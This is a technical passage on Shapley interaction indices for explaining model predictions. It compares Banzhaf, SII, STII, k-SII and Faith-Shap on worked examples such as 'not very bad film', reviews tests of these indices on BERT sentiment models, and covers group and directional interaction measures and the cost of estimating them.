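The Banzhaf index weights all contexts equally, as if a fair coin decided whether each feature outside $S$ is present. Most contexts therefore contain about half of those features. For a pair in a twenty-word input, the empty context has a weight of 1/262,144. The pair scores in the running example are the same as under SII, because "very" is present half the time under both indices. The single words score 4.75 for "not", −0.25 for "very", −2.25 for "bad" and 1 for "film". These add up to 3.25, not 4, so the Banzhaf index lacks efficiency even for single features.

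Instead, the index has a property called generalized 2-efficiency, which means that if two features merge into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of their separate scores. If "not" and "very" merge into one unit, its Banzhaf value is 4.5, the sum of the words' separate values, 4.75 and −0.25. The unit's Shapley value is also 4.5, but the words' separate Shapley values add up to 5. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, give a practical reason to want this property. One parser may keep "isn't" whole while another splits it into "is" and "n't", and an explanation shouldn't depend on that choice.

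Patel and colleagues proved that only the Banzhaf interaction index combines this property with symmetry, monotonicity, and a condition that fixes the score of the full set at its Möbius coefficient. Monotonicity means that if the discrete derivative of $S$ goes up in some contexts and down in none, the score of $S$ must go up. They object that STII violates monotonicity below the top order. In the function $c\,x_1x_2x_3$, a larger $c$ strengthens the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ whenever $x_3$ is present, yet STII at order 3 gives the pair 0 for every $c$. They report a Banzhaf score of $c$ for the pair, but their formula gives $c/2$, since the derivative is $c$ when $x_3$ is present and 0 when it is absent. This error doesn't affect their argument, because $c/2$ also grows with $c$.

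### The case against SII

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested SII on the same two functions they used to illustrate STII. In $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$, SII gives each pair $c/2$, whereas STII gives $c/3$, so under SII the three pairs together score $3c/2$ for an interaction worth $c$. The excess grows with the number of interacting features. In a product of $n$ features, SII gives each pair $1/(n-1)$ and all the pairs together $n/2$, although the product is never more than 1.

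They then considered a repair that subtracts half of each pair's score from the Shapley values of its two members. Their preprint gives the corrected score of each single feature as $1-c/3$, and they object that it turns negative when $c$ exceeds 3. This score is wrong. Each feature has a Shapley value of $1+c/3$ and belongs to two pairs that each score $c/2$, so the repair subtracts $c/2$ in total and leaves $1-c/6$. Only this value satisfies efficiency, since $3(1-c/6)+3c/2=3+c$. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because the correct score turns negative when $c$ exceeds 6.

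In the three-feature majority vote, SII gives every pair 0 and the triple −2. STII at order 3 also gives the triple −2. Dhamdhere and colleagues found SII's zeros for the pairs unexpected, since any two votes are enough to win.

The zeros come from cancellation. Two voters have a joint effect of +1 when the third is absent, because they win together and neither wins alone. When the third is present, their joint effect is −1, because either of them would have been enough. SII weights the two contexts equally and gives 0, while STII weights them 2 to 1 and gives 1/3. Whenever only the number of features present matters, SII for a pair is what the last feature to arrive adds minus what the first one adds, all divided by $n-1$. A majority is normally settled between the first vote and the last, so neither of those votes adds anything and every pair scores 0, which is a real weakness in SII as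 a summary of such games.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also show that the sum of SII scores over all sets grows without limit as voters are added, and that its sign alternates. Efficiency keeps the STII total at 1, but individual scores can still be large. For five voters at order 5, STII gives each triple a score of 1, each set of four −3 and the full set 6.

Their examples are therefore a good argument against adding SII scores together, but a weaker one against using SII to compare one pair with another, since comparing pairs doesn't require a meaningful total.

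### k-SII: correcting the lower orders

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended the same repair to every order. Their index, k-SII, keeps the SII scores for sets of size $k$ and adjusts the smaller sets until everything adds up. They called the results $n$-Shapley values. The definition starts from the Shapley values at order 1 and moves up one order at a time:

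$$\Phi^k_S=\begin{cases}I^{\text{SII}}_S & \text{if } |S|=k,\\[4pt] \displaystyle\Phi^{k-1}_S+B_{k-|S|}\sum_{\substack{U\supset S\\|U|=k}}I^{\text{SII}}_U & \text{if } |S|<k.\end{cases}$$

The $B$s are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin $B_1=-\tfrac12$, $B_2=\tfrac16$, $B_3=0$. They are the coefficients that make the scores efficient at every order. At order 2, the rule subtracts half of each pair's score from the score of each member, the correction that Dhamdhere and colleagues had tried.

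In the running example, "not" has a Shapley value of 5 and belongs to pairs that score 9.5 and 1.5, so its corrected score is $5-\tfrac12(9.5+1.5)=-0.5$. "Very" also gets −0.5, "bad" gets −6.5 and "film" keeps its 1. The word scores sum to −6.5 and the pair scores to 10.5, for a total of 4. At order 3, the triple scores 3. Each pair inside it loses half of that (1.5), and each of its words gains a sixth (0.5). The pairs then score 8, −2 and 0, and the three words score 0, 0 and −6. These are the Möbius coefficients, which STII also gives at order 3.

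The match is expected, because Bordt and von Luxburg proved that if a model has no interactions among more than $k$ features, then k-SII, STII and Faith-Shap all give the same scores at order $k$. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, even nonlinear ones, each feature's Shapley value equals its own term in the sum. The theorem requires marginal masking, or conditional masking with independent features.

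The indices can therefore disagree only about models with interactions among more features than the explanation covers, and Bordt and von Luxburg found that such models are common. They measured the average number of features per interaction, weighted by the interaction's strength, in four kinds of classifier on four small datasets. A random forest trained to predict income relied on interactions among many features. So did a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each case by the most similar cases in the training data, even though it tended to be less accurate than a model with no interactions. Explanations of order 2 would leave out much of what these models do, and each index would distribute the remainder differently.

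A reader can also recover the Shapley values from the order-2 scores by adding half of each pair's score to each of its two members. For "not", this gives $-0.5+4.75+0.75=5$. Bordt and von Luxburg draw their bar charts this way, stacking a feature's share of each interaction in its bar. The same method works for STII, where "not" gets $0+4.5+0.5=5$, and for any other index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, because these four conditions ensure that the members of a pure interaction get equal shares of it.

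### Faith-Shap: the best short formula

Tsai and colleagues started from a different property of the Shapley value. If an analyst tries to predict $v(S)$ for every subset by adding up one number per feature, the Shapley values are the best numbers to use, under a particular weighting of the subsets. Faith-Shap allows numbers for sets of up to $k$ features and chooses all of them to minimise the weighted squared error

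$$\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\ne N}\mu(S)\Bigl[v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\,|T|\le k}\mathcal E_T\Bigr]^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

on condition that the prediction is exact for the empty set and the full set. The second of these conditions gives efficiency. The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets. With four features, a subset of one or three counts twice as much as a subset of two.

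In Möbius coefficients, with $s=|S|$ and $t=|T|$, the solution is

$$\mathcal E_S=a(S)+(-1)^{k-s}\,\frac{s}{k+s}\binom ks\sum_{T\supset S,\;t>k}\frac{\binom{t-1}{k}}{\binom{t+k-1}{k+s}}\,a(T).$$

At order 2, the three-word interaction in the running example adds half of its +3 to each pair and subtracts a sixth of it from each single word. k-SII makes the same adjustments, so the two indices give the same scores. In general, they differ at order 2 only if some interaction involves at least four features.

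| Set | STII | SII | Banzhaf | k-SII and Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 5 | 4.75 | −0.5 |
| very | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| bad | −6 | −2 | −2.25 | −6.5 |
| film | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| not, bad | 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| very, bad | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| not, very | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **4** | **14.5** | **13.75** | **4** |

Faith-Shap gives "not" a score of −0.5, even though "not" alone has no effect, because it allows small errors on single words to reduce the errors on phrases. STII predicts each single word exactly but is off by 1 for "not bad", "very bad" and "not very". Faith-Shap is off by 0.5 for each of those phrases and for each of the three words. Its squared error, summed over all 16 subsets, is 3, compared with 6 for STII.

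Tsai and colleagues proved that Faith-Shap is the only index of this best-fit type that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Being a best fit is itself a fifth requirement, since STII and k-SII satisfy the same four conditions, though Tsai and colleagues present it as more natural than adding a fifth axiom. This requirement has the advantage of a plain meaning, which an analyst can accept or reject.

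The weights can also be chosen differently. Weighting every subset equally, without requiring the fit to be exact anywhere, gives the Faith-Banzhaf index, which has generalized 2-efficiency instead of efficiency. Its scores for sets of size $k$ are the Banzhaf interaction scores, but its scores for smaller sets differ because they are fitted jointly with those of the larger sets.

### A product of four features

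The simplest game for which all five indices give different numbers is a product of four features, which equals 1 if all four are present and 0 otherwise. At order 2, only single features and pairs get scores, so those scores have to account for the four-way interaction.

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| STII | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| SII | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
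| Banzhaf | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| k-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |

If each of the other two features is present with probability $p$, the expected joint effect of a pair is $p^2$. The indices give different pair scores because they weight the values of $p$ differently when averaging this effect. SII weights all values from 0 to 1 equally, which gives 1/3. STII uses the weight $2(1-p)$, which emphasises small contexts and gives 1/6. Faith-Shap uses $6p(1-p)$, which emphasises values of $p$ near $\tfrac12$ and gives 3/10. The Banzhaf index uses only the value at $p=\tfrac12$, which is 1/4.

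In the running example, the same curve for "not" and "bad" is the straight line $8+3p$, so any weighting that is symmetric around one half gives its midpoint value, 9.5. Only STII gives a different number, because its weighting is not symmetric.

k-SII and Faith-Shap give each individual feature a negative score, even though adding a feature to this game never lowers the output. These scores would fall further if the product were worth 2 instead of 1, so both indices violate the monotonicity condition that Patel and colleagues criticized STII for violating. In Faith-Shap, the negative scores offset the positive pair scores on partial inputs, where the true output is 0. Reading −1/5 as the effect of one feature is therefore misleading.

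k-SII was not designed to fit partial inputs, and with longer products this becomes a serious problem. Take again the model that responds only to a fixed phrase of twenty words. At order 2, k-SII gives each word −0.45 and each pair 1/19, so the single words total −9 and the pairs total 10. The scores inside any ten of the words add up to about −2.1, although the model's output there is 0. Under Faith-Shap the totals are about −1.7 and 2.7, and the sum for ten words is −0.2. STII gives a sum of about 0.24. Efficiency does nothing to prevent large scores of opposite sign from building up.

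### Tests on invented teams

Faith-Shap does much better than STII in Tsai and colleagues' game of 11 workers, where a lone worker earns nothing and each pair lowers the team's total by $p$. With $p=0.1$, Faith-Shap at order 2 gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the expected 1 and −0.1. With $p=0.2$, it gives 0.95 and −0.191.

Much of the difference comes from how the indices weight the one context in which a pair starts with nobody else. Its weight is 2/11 in STII, 1/10 in SII and 1/22 in Faith-Shap. SII gives the pairs exactly 0 when $p=0.1$, because the first and the last worker to arrive both add nothing. k-SII corrects SII's lower orders, but by the formula above it still gives each pair 0, and it gives each worker 0.5. These values are efficient, but they leave out the loss from cooperation entirely.

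In the wind-turbine game, Faith-Shap gives each member 1.20 and each pair 0.07, which matches the expected positive interaction. SII, like STII, gives the pairs a negative score, −0.12. Both games suit an index that gives very small groups little weight. In a majority vote among three voters, however, Faith-Shap at order 2 gives each voter 1/3 and each pair 0, so the complaint that SII shows no pairwise interaction in a majority also applies to Faith-Shap.

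### Tests on film reviews

For a real model, Tsai and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 language model, which they had trained to classify film reviews from the first two sentences of each. It classified 82% of them correctly. They masked words by deleting them and explained the model's predicted probability that a review was positive.

One review ended "I was completely blown away." Faith-Shap gave "blown" and "away" the strongest interaction in the review, 0.283 in the main results and 0.293 in the appendix. STII gave the pair 0.345 and SII 0.318. Tsai and colleagues say the score is positive because the phrase needs both words to have its meaning. The clearest case was a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", where "Never" scored −0.163 and "forgot" −0.254, but the pair scored 0.818. A list of single-word scores would have shown two negative words in a review that the model rated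 as almost certainly positive.

The three indices mostly agreed on the top pair, ranking the same one highest in four of the five published reviews. In the fifth, Faith-Shap and STII ranked "appalling" and "waste" first, while SII ranked "tried" and "watch" first. The sizes of the scores are harder to compare. Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap with a penalty that pulls scores toward zero, which may partly explain its smaller scores. They also print two values for "only" and "good" in another review, −0.375 and −0.243, which differ from each other by more than the second differs from the SII score of −0.280.

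Tsai and colleagues make the stronger claim that STII's single-word scores, which come from one-word "reviews", are uninformative. The Faith-Shap lists include both informative single words, such as "remember" at 0.337 in the "blown away" review, and pairs on a common scale. The top 15 entries in the STII lists for these reviews are all pairs. But the evidence is limited to five selected reviews, and Tsai and colleagues judged whether the results made sense by reading them.

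They also compared speed, on 50 reviews of 15 words each, which are short enough to compute the exact scores from all 32,768 subsets. To bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001, Faith-Shap needed 887 runs of the model, STII 2,781 and SII 3,960. On a bank-marketing dataset with 17 features and a tree-based model, the figures were 894, 7,368 and 10,422. These differences reflect the estimation method as well as the index, because they estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two by sampling random orders. A better way to estimate STII or SII could narrow the gap.

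### Which index for which question?

In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) say that how to choose an index for a given explanation task is understudied, and their own guide covers single players and merged groups but not interactions. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods for scoring single features disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. For interactions, it is often easier to start with how the reader will use the numbers.

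SII and the Banzhaf index can both be used to measure how strongly two features interact across many contexts, if the scores don't need to add up. SII fits well in a report of Shapley values because it measures how much one feature's presence changes another's Shapley value. The Banzhaf index is better when the division into features is arbitrary, as with words that a parser may split.

STII is best for describing how an output builds up from an empty input, first through single features and then through pairs. This description is informative if the empty input means something, such as a patient with average readings, but much less so if it is a string of deleted words. k-SII at order 2 turns existing Shapley values and SII scores into an explanation whose scores add up to the change in output from the empty input. It does this without running the model again, but it can be badly wrong when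 large interactions are present. Faith-Shap is best for predicting what the model would do with some of its features removed, because it minimises the error of that prediction.

Comparing two of the efficient indices can also reveal interactions larger than the order of explanation, $k$. STII, k-SII and Faith-Shap must agree if the model has no such interactions, so any difference between them beyond estimation error proves that some exist. In "not very bad film", two indices of order 2 give 9 and 9.5 for the pair "not" and "bad", so some interaction must involve at least three words.

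## How can a group of three or more features be analysed?

The words "not", "very" and "bad" have a joint effect of 3 that no pair among them accounts for. An analyst may also want to know the sum of all interactions within the group, including those between pairs, or the whole phrase's contribution to the score, and each of the three quantities has its own measure.

| Question about the group | Measure | "not", "very", "bad" |
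|---|---|---|
| What does only the full group add? | Möbius coefficient, or the triple's score in an index | 3 |
| What do all the interactions inside the group add? | Interaction benefit | 9 |
| What does the group contribute as one player? | Shapley value of the merged group | 3 |

The two answers of 3 are equal only by coincidence. The contribution of the whole phrase also includes the effect of "bad" (−6) and the two pair effects (8 and −2), which happen to sum to 0. If the effect of "bad" alone were −7, the phrase would contribute 2, while the other two answers would still be 3 and 9.

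The triple's Möbius coefficient equals its index scores because the example has no four-word interaction. If there were one, SII would add half of that interaction's value to the triple's score, and STII at order 3 would add a quarter.

### Treating a group as one player

An analyst can merge a group $S$ into a single player, written $[S]$, whose members enter and leave the game together. This player has a Shapley value like any other. Merging "not very bad" gives two players, the phrase and "film". The phrase adds 3 whether it enters before or after "film", so its Shapley value is 3.

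The separate Shapley values of the three words also add up to 3, but only because none of them interacts with "film". The pair "not" and "bad" does interact with "very", which is outside the pair. As a merged player the pair is worth 2.5, while the two words' separate Shapley values add up to 3. The difference comes from how the three-word effect of +3 is divided. The merged pair splits it equally with "very" and gets 1.5, but as separate players "not" and "bad" each get a third of it, for a total of 2.

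A merged value measures how much a phrase matters, not whether its words interact. If one feature always adds 1 to the model's output and another always adds 2, their merged value is 3 even though they don't interact.

### The interaction benefit

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, compared the merged group with its members working separately. They gave the example "he is a green hand", in which "green" and "hand" jointly mean a novice instead of a hand that is green. Their interaction benefit is

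$$B(S)=\phi^{(N\setminus S)\cup\{[S]\}}([S])-\sum_{i\in S}\phi^{(N\setminus S)\cup\{i\}}(i),$$

where each superscript lists the players in the game. Every member $i$ has a game of its own, which includes the features outside the group but none of the other members.

In the running example, without the other two words, "not" and "very" are each worth 0 and "bad" is worth −6. The benefit is therefore $3-(0+0-6)=9$. Each word must be valued with the other members removed, because the ordinary Shapley values of 5, 0 and −2 already include each word's share of the interactions, and subtracting them would give a benefit of 0.

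Möbius coefficients show exactly what the benefit contains. Let $L$ be a non-empty part of the group and $W$ a set of features outside it. In the merged game, an interaction among the features in $L\cup W$ involves $|W|+1$ players: the merged group and the members of $W$. The group gets an equal share, so

$$\phi([S])=\sum_{W\subseteq N\setminus S}\;\sum_{\emptyset\ne L\subseteq S}\frac{a(L\cup W)}{|W|+1}.$$

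The single-member games supply the same terms for each $L$ with one member. Subtracting them leaves

$$B(S)=\sum_{W\subseteq N\setminus S}\;\sum_{\substack{L\subseteq S\\|L|\ge2}}\frac{a(L\cup W)}{|W|+1}.$$

For a pair, the only remaining $L$ is the pair itself, and the formula is the same as SII's. The benefit of "not" and "bad" is $8+\tfrac32=9.5$. The definition gives the same answer. The merged pair is worth 2.5, "not" without "bad" is worth 0, and "bad" without "not" is worth −7, so the benefit is $2.5-0-(-7)=9.5$.

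For larger groups, the benefit is the sum of the SII scores of all subsets $L$ of the group with at least two members, each computed with the rest of the group absent. In the example, the scores are 8 for "not" and "bad", −2 for "very" and "bad", 0 for "not" and "very", and 3 for all three words, so the benefit is 9.

Two other papers from the same research group, *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) and a technical note by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, give the sum without the condition that the rest of the feature group is absent. With all four words in the game, the SII scores sum to 13.5 instead of 9, because each pair's score then includes half of the three-word effect.

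### Within and between subgroups

If $S$ consists of two separate subgroups $S_1$ and $S_2$, its benefit splits into three parts:

$$B(S)=B(S_1)+B(S_2)+B_{\text{between}}(S_1,S_2).$$

A single word has no interactions inside it, so its benefit is 0. The phrase "not very bad" can split in three ways.

| Split | Benefit within | Benefit between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "very bad" | −0.5 | 9.5 | 9 |
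| "not … bad" and "very" | 9.5 | −0.5 | 9 |
| "not very" and "bad" | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9 |

The benefit between two subgroups can differ from the sum of the interactions that cross the split. Three interactions connect "very" to "not … bad": −2 with "bad", 0 with "not" and +3 with both. They sum to 1, but the benefit between the subgroups is −0.5. The difference of 1.5 is half of the three-word interaction. That half is already included in the benefit of "not … bad", which is 9.5 instead of 8 because "very" was still a player in the game used to calculate it.

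Zhang, Zhou and colleagues give this correction explicitly. The benefit between two subgroups is the sum of the crossing interactions plus a term for each subgroup, which is its benefit when the other subgroup is absent minus its benefit when the other's members are available as ordinary players. Here that is $1+(8-9.5)=-0.5$. The benefit between two phrases can therefore be negative even when their crossing interactions sum to a positive number. This matters when reading the paper's trees, which are built by joining neighbouring phrases according to these benefits.

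The number of crossing interactions also grows quickly. "The sun" and "is shining" have nine, one for each way of choosing at least one word from each phrase.

### When positive and negative effects cancel

The benefit of 9 is $8-2+3$, so the total doesn't show that one of the effects is negative. With a pair effect of −11 instead of −2, the benefit would be 0, and three strongly interacting words would appear not to interact. One remedy is to add up the absolute values, which gives $8+2+3=13$. But a group of $m$ features has $2^m-m-1$ possible interactions, which is 4 for three words and 1,013 for ten.

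Zhang, Xie and colleagues avoid listing them all by dividing the group into coalitions. Each coalition counts as a merged player, and its value is its Shapley value when the rest of the group is absent. They look for the division with the highest total and the one with the lowest. Subtracting the values of the separate members gives $B_{\max}$ and $B_{\min}$, and the difference between these is their measure of interaction, $T$:

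$$T(S)=B_{\max}(S)-B_{\min}(S)=\max_\Omega\sum_{C\in\Omega}\phi([C])-\min_\Omega\sum_{C\in\Omega}\phi([C]),$$

where $\Omega$ is a division of the group and $C$ is one of its coalitions. "Not very bad" has five possible divisions.

| Division | Total value | Gain over separate words |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 3 | 9 |
| "not … bad" / "very" | 2 | 8 |
| "not very" / "bad" | −6 | 0 |
| All three separate | −6 | 0 |
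| "not" / "very bad" | −8 | −2 |

So $B_{\max}$ is 9, $B_{\min}$ is −2 and $T$ is 11. The lowest total comes from separating "not" from "very bad", which isolates the one negative interaction. $T$ is less than the absolute sum of 13 because no division can include both positive effects without the negative one.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues claim only that $T$ is "highly related" to the absolute sum, and it can leave out an effect entirely. In the three-feature majority vote, each pair has a coefficient of 1 and the triple has −2, so the absolute values sum to 5. No coalition of voters is worth less than its members are separately, so $B_{\min}$ is 0. $T$ is therefore only 1 and leaves out the triple's effect of −2.

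Checking every division takes too long for larger groups, so Zhang, Xie and colleagues allow only neighbouring words to share a coalition and assign each pair of adjacent words a probability of being in the same coalition. Their algorithm samples divisions from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities to raise the expected total for $B_{\max}$ or lower it for $B_{\min}$. In the example, the neighbour rule excludes the division "not … bad" / "very", but this changes neither $B_{\max}$ nor $B_{\min}$.

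### Tests on formulas and language models

To check whether their algorithm found the right coalitions, Zhang, Xie and colleagues generated 10,000 formulas of each of three kinds, with inputs of 0 or 1. A typical formula was $x_1+x_2x_3+x_4x_5$. A correct division keeps the variables in a product or an AND together and separates those in an OR. Each method's score is the share of operations it grouped correctly.

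| Method | Sums and products | AND and OR | Sums and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grouping | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Importance of single variables | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.846 |
| Pairwise Shapley interactions | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Search over coalitions | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The search worked, but merging variables with positive pairwise interactions worked almost as well. In the paper's example formulas, each product or power involves only two variables, so they are a weak test of a method meant for larger groups.

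The other tests used five kinds of neural network, including BERT and an LSTM, trained to classify sentiment and to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Zhang, Xie and colleagues could compute $T$ exactly for sentences of fewer than 12 words, and they found the estimates for these sentences accurate after 100 rounds of adjustment. With more than 1,000 samples, repeated estimates differed by less than a tenth of the average size of $T$.

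In the paper's film review examples, BERT usually treated a noun phrase or short clause as one coalition and divided longer groups at conjunctions and punctuation. Interactions also grew stronger from BERT's early layers to its later ones. The groupings look sensible, but the neighbour rule already makes phrase-like coalitions more likely, and the paper doesn't measure how often the groupings match a parser's.

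They also used the two extreme divisions to examine mistakes. One review commended a flawed horror film for its "straight-ahead approach to creepiness", but BERT wrongly classified it as negative. The division with the highest total grouped "humorless horror movie", which they took as the source of the error. The division with the lowest total grouped the words of praise. This interpretation makes sense only if $v$ is the score of the class that BERT predicted, but the paper's general definition for classifiers uses the true class. Anyone repeating the analysis needs to choose between the two classes first, because changing the class can reverse which coalitions support the error.

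### Reading the sign of a triple

The sign of a triple's score shows whether each feature raises or lowers the interaction between the other two, as the recursive axiom of SII implies.

The triple's score of +3 therefore has three equally valid readings:

- "very" strengthens the interaction between "not" and "bad", from 8 to 11;
- "not" reverses the interaction between "very" and "bad", from −2 to 1;
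- "bad" creates an interaction between "not" and "very", which rises from 0 to 3.

A triple can have a positive Möbius coefficient whether its features cooperate or substitute for one another. The coefficient is +1 in a model that outputs 1 only if all three features are present, and also in a model that outputs 1 if any of them is. In the second model, the features are perfect substitutes. Each feature has a coefficient of +1, and each pair has a coefficient of −1 because a second feature adds nothing. These six coefficients sum to 0, so the triple's must be +1 for the total to equal the model's output of 1.

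The merged group is also worth 1 in both models. Only the interaction benefit differs, being $1-0=1$ when all three features are necessary and $1-3=-2$ when any one is enough. The benefit is thus a better guide than the top-order score to whether the features in a group mainly cooperate or mainly duplicate each other.

### Substitutes and switches

A negative interaction between two features doesn't always mean that one can replace the other. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) gives two cases with the same interaction score but opposite logic. Two features take random values between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 counts as high. One model outputs 1 if either feature is high, and the other outputs 1 only if both are. Absent features take random values.

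| Features present | OR model, both features high | AND model, $x_1$ high and $x_2$ low |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **Interaction** | **−0.25** | **−0.25** |

In the OR model, $x_2$ makes $x_1$ unnecessary. In the AND model, the low value of $x_2$ stops $x_1$ from having an effect. To distinguish these cases, Oh compares what a feature adds alone with what it adds to the full input, and also measures the effect of the remaining features without it. In both models, $x_1$ adds 0.25 alone and nothing to the full input, but $x_2$ alone raises the output by 0.25 in the OR model and lowers it by 0.25 in the AND model. Oh labels a feature redundant if the remaining features compensate for at least half of the lost effect, and gated otherwise.

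The other four labels are inactive, standalone, amplified and reversed. In "not very bad film", "film" is standalone because it adds 1 both alone and in the full phrase. "Not" adds 0 alone and 11 in the full phrase, and "very" adds 0 alone and 1 in the full phrase, so both are amplified. "Bad" is reversed because it adds −6 alone and +3 in the full phrase.

Oh tested the labels on tree ensembles and neural networks fitted to functions with known logic. A rule based only on a feature's own score and the pair score from k-SII never separated substitution from gating. Oh's method correctly identified 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones. The same rules applied to k-SII scores, with the total attribution of the remaining features included, were 88–91% accurate overall, compared with 86–88% for the original method. The information needed to separate substitution from gating is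 therefore available from Shapley scores, but not from the interaction score alone.

The labels compare one feature with all the others together. They can show that something amplifies "not", but they can't identify the cause as "bad", or as "very" and "bad" jointly. Oh leaves labels for small sets of features to future work.

The sign also depends on the reference values. For a term $c\,x_ix_j$ with independent features and random replacement values, the interaction is $c(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)$, where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the features' averages. Even if $c$ is negative, the interaction is positive when one value is above average and the other below. The sign can therefore differ between groups in the same model. In a random forest that predicted medical charges, the interaction between smoking and the other features averaged +7,198 dollars for smokers with a body-mass index of at least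 30, and −8,804 dollars for smokers with a lower index.

### Does an interaction have a direction?

The measures so far give two features one shared score. Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, argued that influence can be one-sided. For example, they reported that in "you might not buy the ideas", "might" affects the contribution of "not" more than "not" affects that of "might". Their asymmetric Shapley interaction value (ASIV) is what feature $i$ adds when $j$ is present minus what it adds when $j$ is absent, averaged over the orders in which $j$ comes before $i$.

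For a pair, however, that difference is the discrete derivative, which is the same in both directions. When "bad" comes first, "not" adds 10 on average, and it would add 0 in the same contexts without "bad". When "not" comes first, "bad" adds $\tfrac83$ on average, and it would add $-\tfrac{22}3$ without "not". The two words add different amounts in each other's presence, but both differences are 10. Any gap between the scores for the two directions must therefore come from sampling error or from code that departs from the published formula.

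Lu and colleagues tested ASIV by converting its graphs into word rankings, deleting the top 20% of words and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For BERT on short film reviews, it fell by 0.193 with the best version of ASIV and by 0.106 with the best rival. For RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, the figures were 0.429 and 0.126. This tests the rankings rather than the directions, and much of the result depends on the masking method. When masking used padding tokens instead of randomly sampled words, the fall for RoBERTa was only 0.166.

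A later definition, from *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025), gives different scores for the two directions. It measures interactions in the logarithm of the predicted probability and subtracts the source feature's average interaction with other sets of features. The score from $j$ to $i$ is then $s_{ij}-m_j$, where $s_{ij}$ is the pair's shared interaction and $m_j$ is the average for $j$. The score from $i$ to $j$ is $s_{ij}-m_i$, so the two differ by $m_i-m_j$. This difference depends only on the two features' averages, so ranking the single features by $m$ determines the direction of every arrow.

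*Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions* also represents pairwise Shapley explanations as a directed graph. It uses the graph to identify the most influential features and to find groups of interchangeable features.

Another approach keeps the interaction symmetric but divides it unequally between the features. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) explains the change in a model's output between two inputs, such as a loan applicant's present circumstances and circumstances that would qualify for credit. It divides each feature's change into small steps and treats every step as a player. For the interaction $x_1x_2^2$, with both features moving from 0 to 1, the Shapley value gives each feature half. As the steps get smaller, the method's shares approach one third for $x_1$ and two thirds for $x_2$, because the output is more sensitive to proportional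 changes in $x_2$.

On a German credit dataset, this changed the ranking of features for 12.3% of applicants. Belahcen and Mussard report that, in a heart-disease model, the equal split gave cholesterol a positive score in a case where it lowered the prediction, and that their method corrected the sign. But the method needs meaningful values between the two inputs. If every feature has only one step, as when words are either present or masked, the split is equal again.

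## How are interactions computed when there are many features?

An exact interaction score for an input of 20 features uses the model's output on all $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ subsets. At 10 milliseconds per masked input, that takes nearly three hours for one prediction, and each additional feature doubles the time. There are also more scores to report, since an input of 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Even one run of the model per triple would be slow. Methods for longer inputs therefore either estimate the scores with random error or rely on an assumption about the model, for example that only a few of its interactions are large.

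### Sampling random orderings

STII averages discrete derivatives over all orderings of the features, so an analyst can estimate it from a random sample of orderings, as Dhamdhere and colleagues suggested. At order $k$, the procedure is:

1. For every set with fewer than $k$ features, compute the discrete derivative at the empty set. These scores are exact.
2. Draw a random ordering of the features.
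3. For each set $S$ of $k$ features, take as context the features that come before every member of $S$.
4. Run the model on that context together with each of the $2^k$ subsets of $S$, and combine the outputs into the discrete derivative.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new orderings and average the results.

A pair needs four runs per ordering and a triple needs eight. For "not" and "bad" in the order film, very, bad, not, the output is 1 for the context alone, 1 with "not" added, −7 with "bad" added and 4 with both. The derivative is therefore $4-1-(-7)+1=11$.

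The derivative for this pair has a variance of 2 across orderings, so an average over 200 orderings has a standard error of 0.1. That average takes 800 runs of the game, but four words have only 16 subsets, so it is faster to run every subset than to sample. Sampling is useful for longer inputs because the number of subsets doubles with every feature, while the number of orderings needed depends on how much the derivative varies between contexts.

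Scores for many sets use the same masked inputs, so storing the model's outputs avoids repeated runs. One ordering then takes one more run than the number of STII scores. At order 2, that is 11 runs for the four words and 211 for 20 features. For 100 features at order 3, it is 166,751 runs, which give only a single noisy estimate for each triple. Each ordering's estimates add up exactly to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate.

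### Choosing a few features in advance

Dhamdhere and colleagues also suggested restricting the calculation to a few influential features. If an analyst ranks 100 words by the size of their Shapley values and keeps the top ten, only 1,024 subsets and 120 triples remain.

Dropping features with small Shapley values is risky because they can still have strong interactions. In "not very bad film", "very" has a Shapley value of 0, so it would be dropped first. "Not" and "bad" then score 8 if "very" is always masked and 11 if it is always present. Neither of these reduced games shows that a third word affects the pair.

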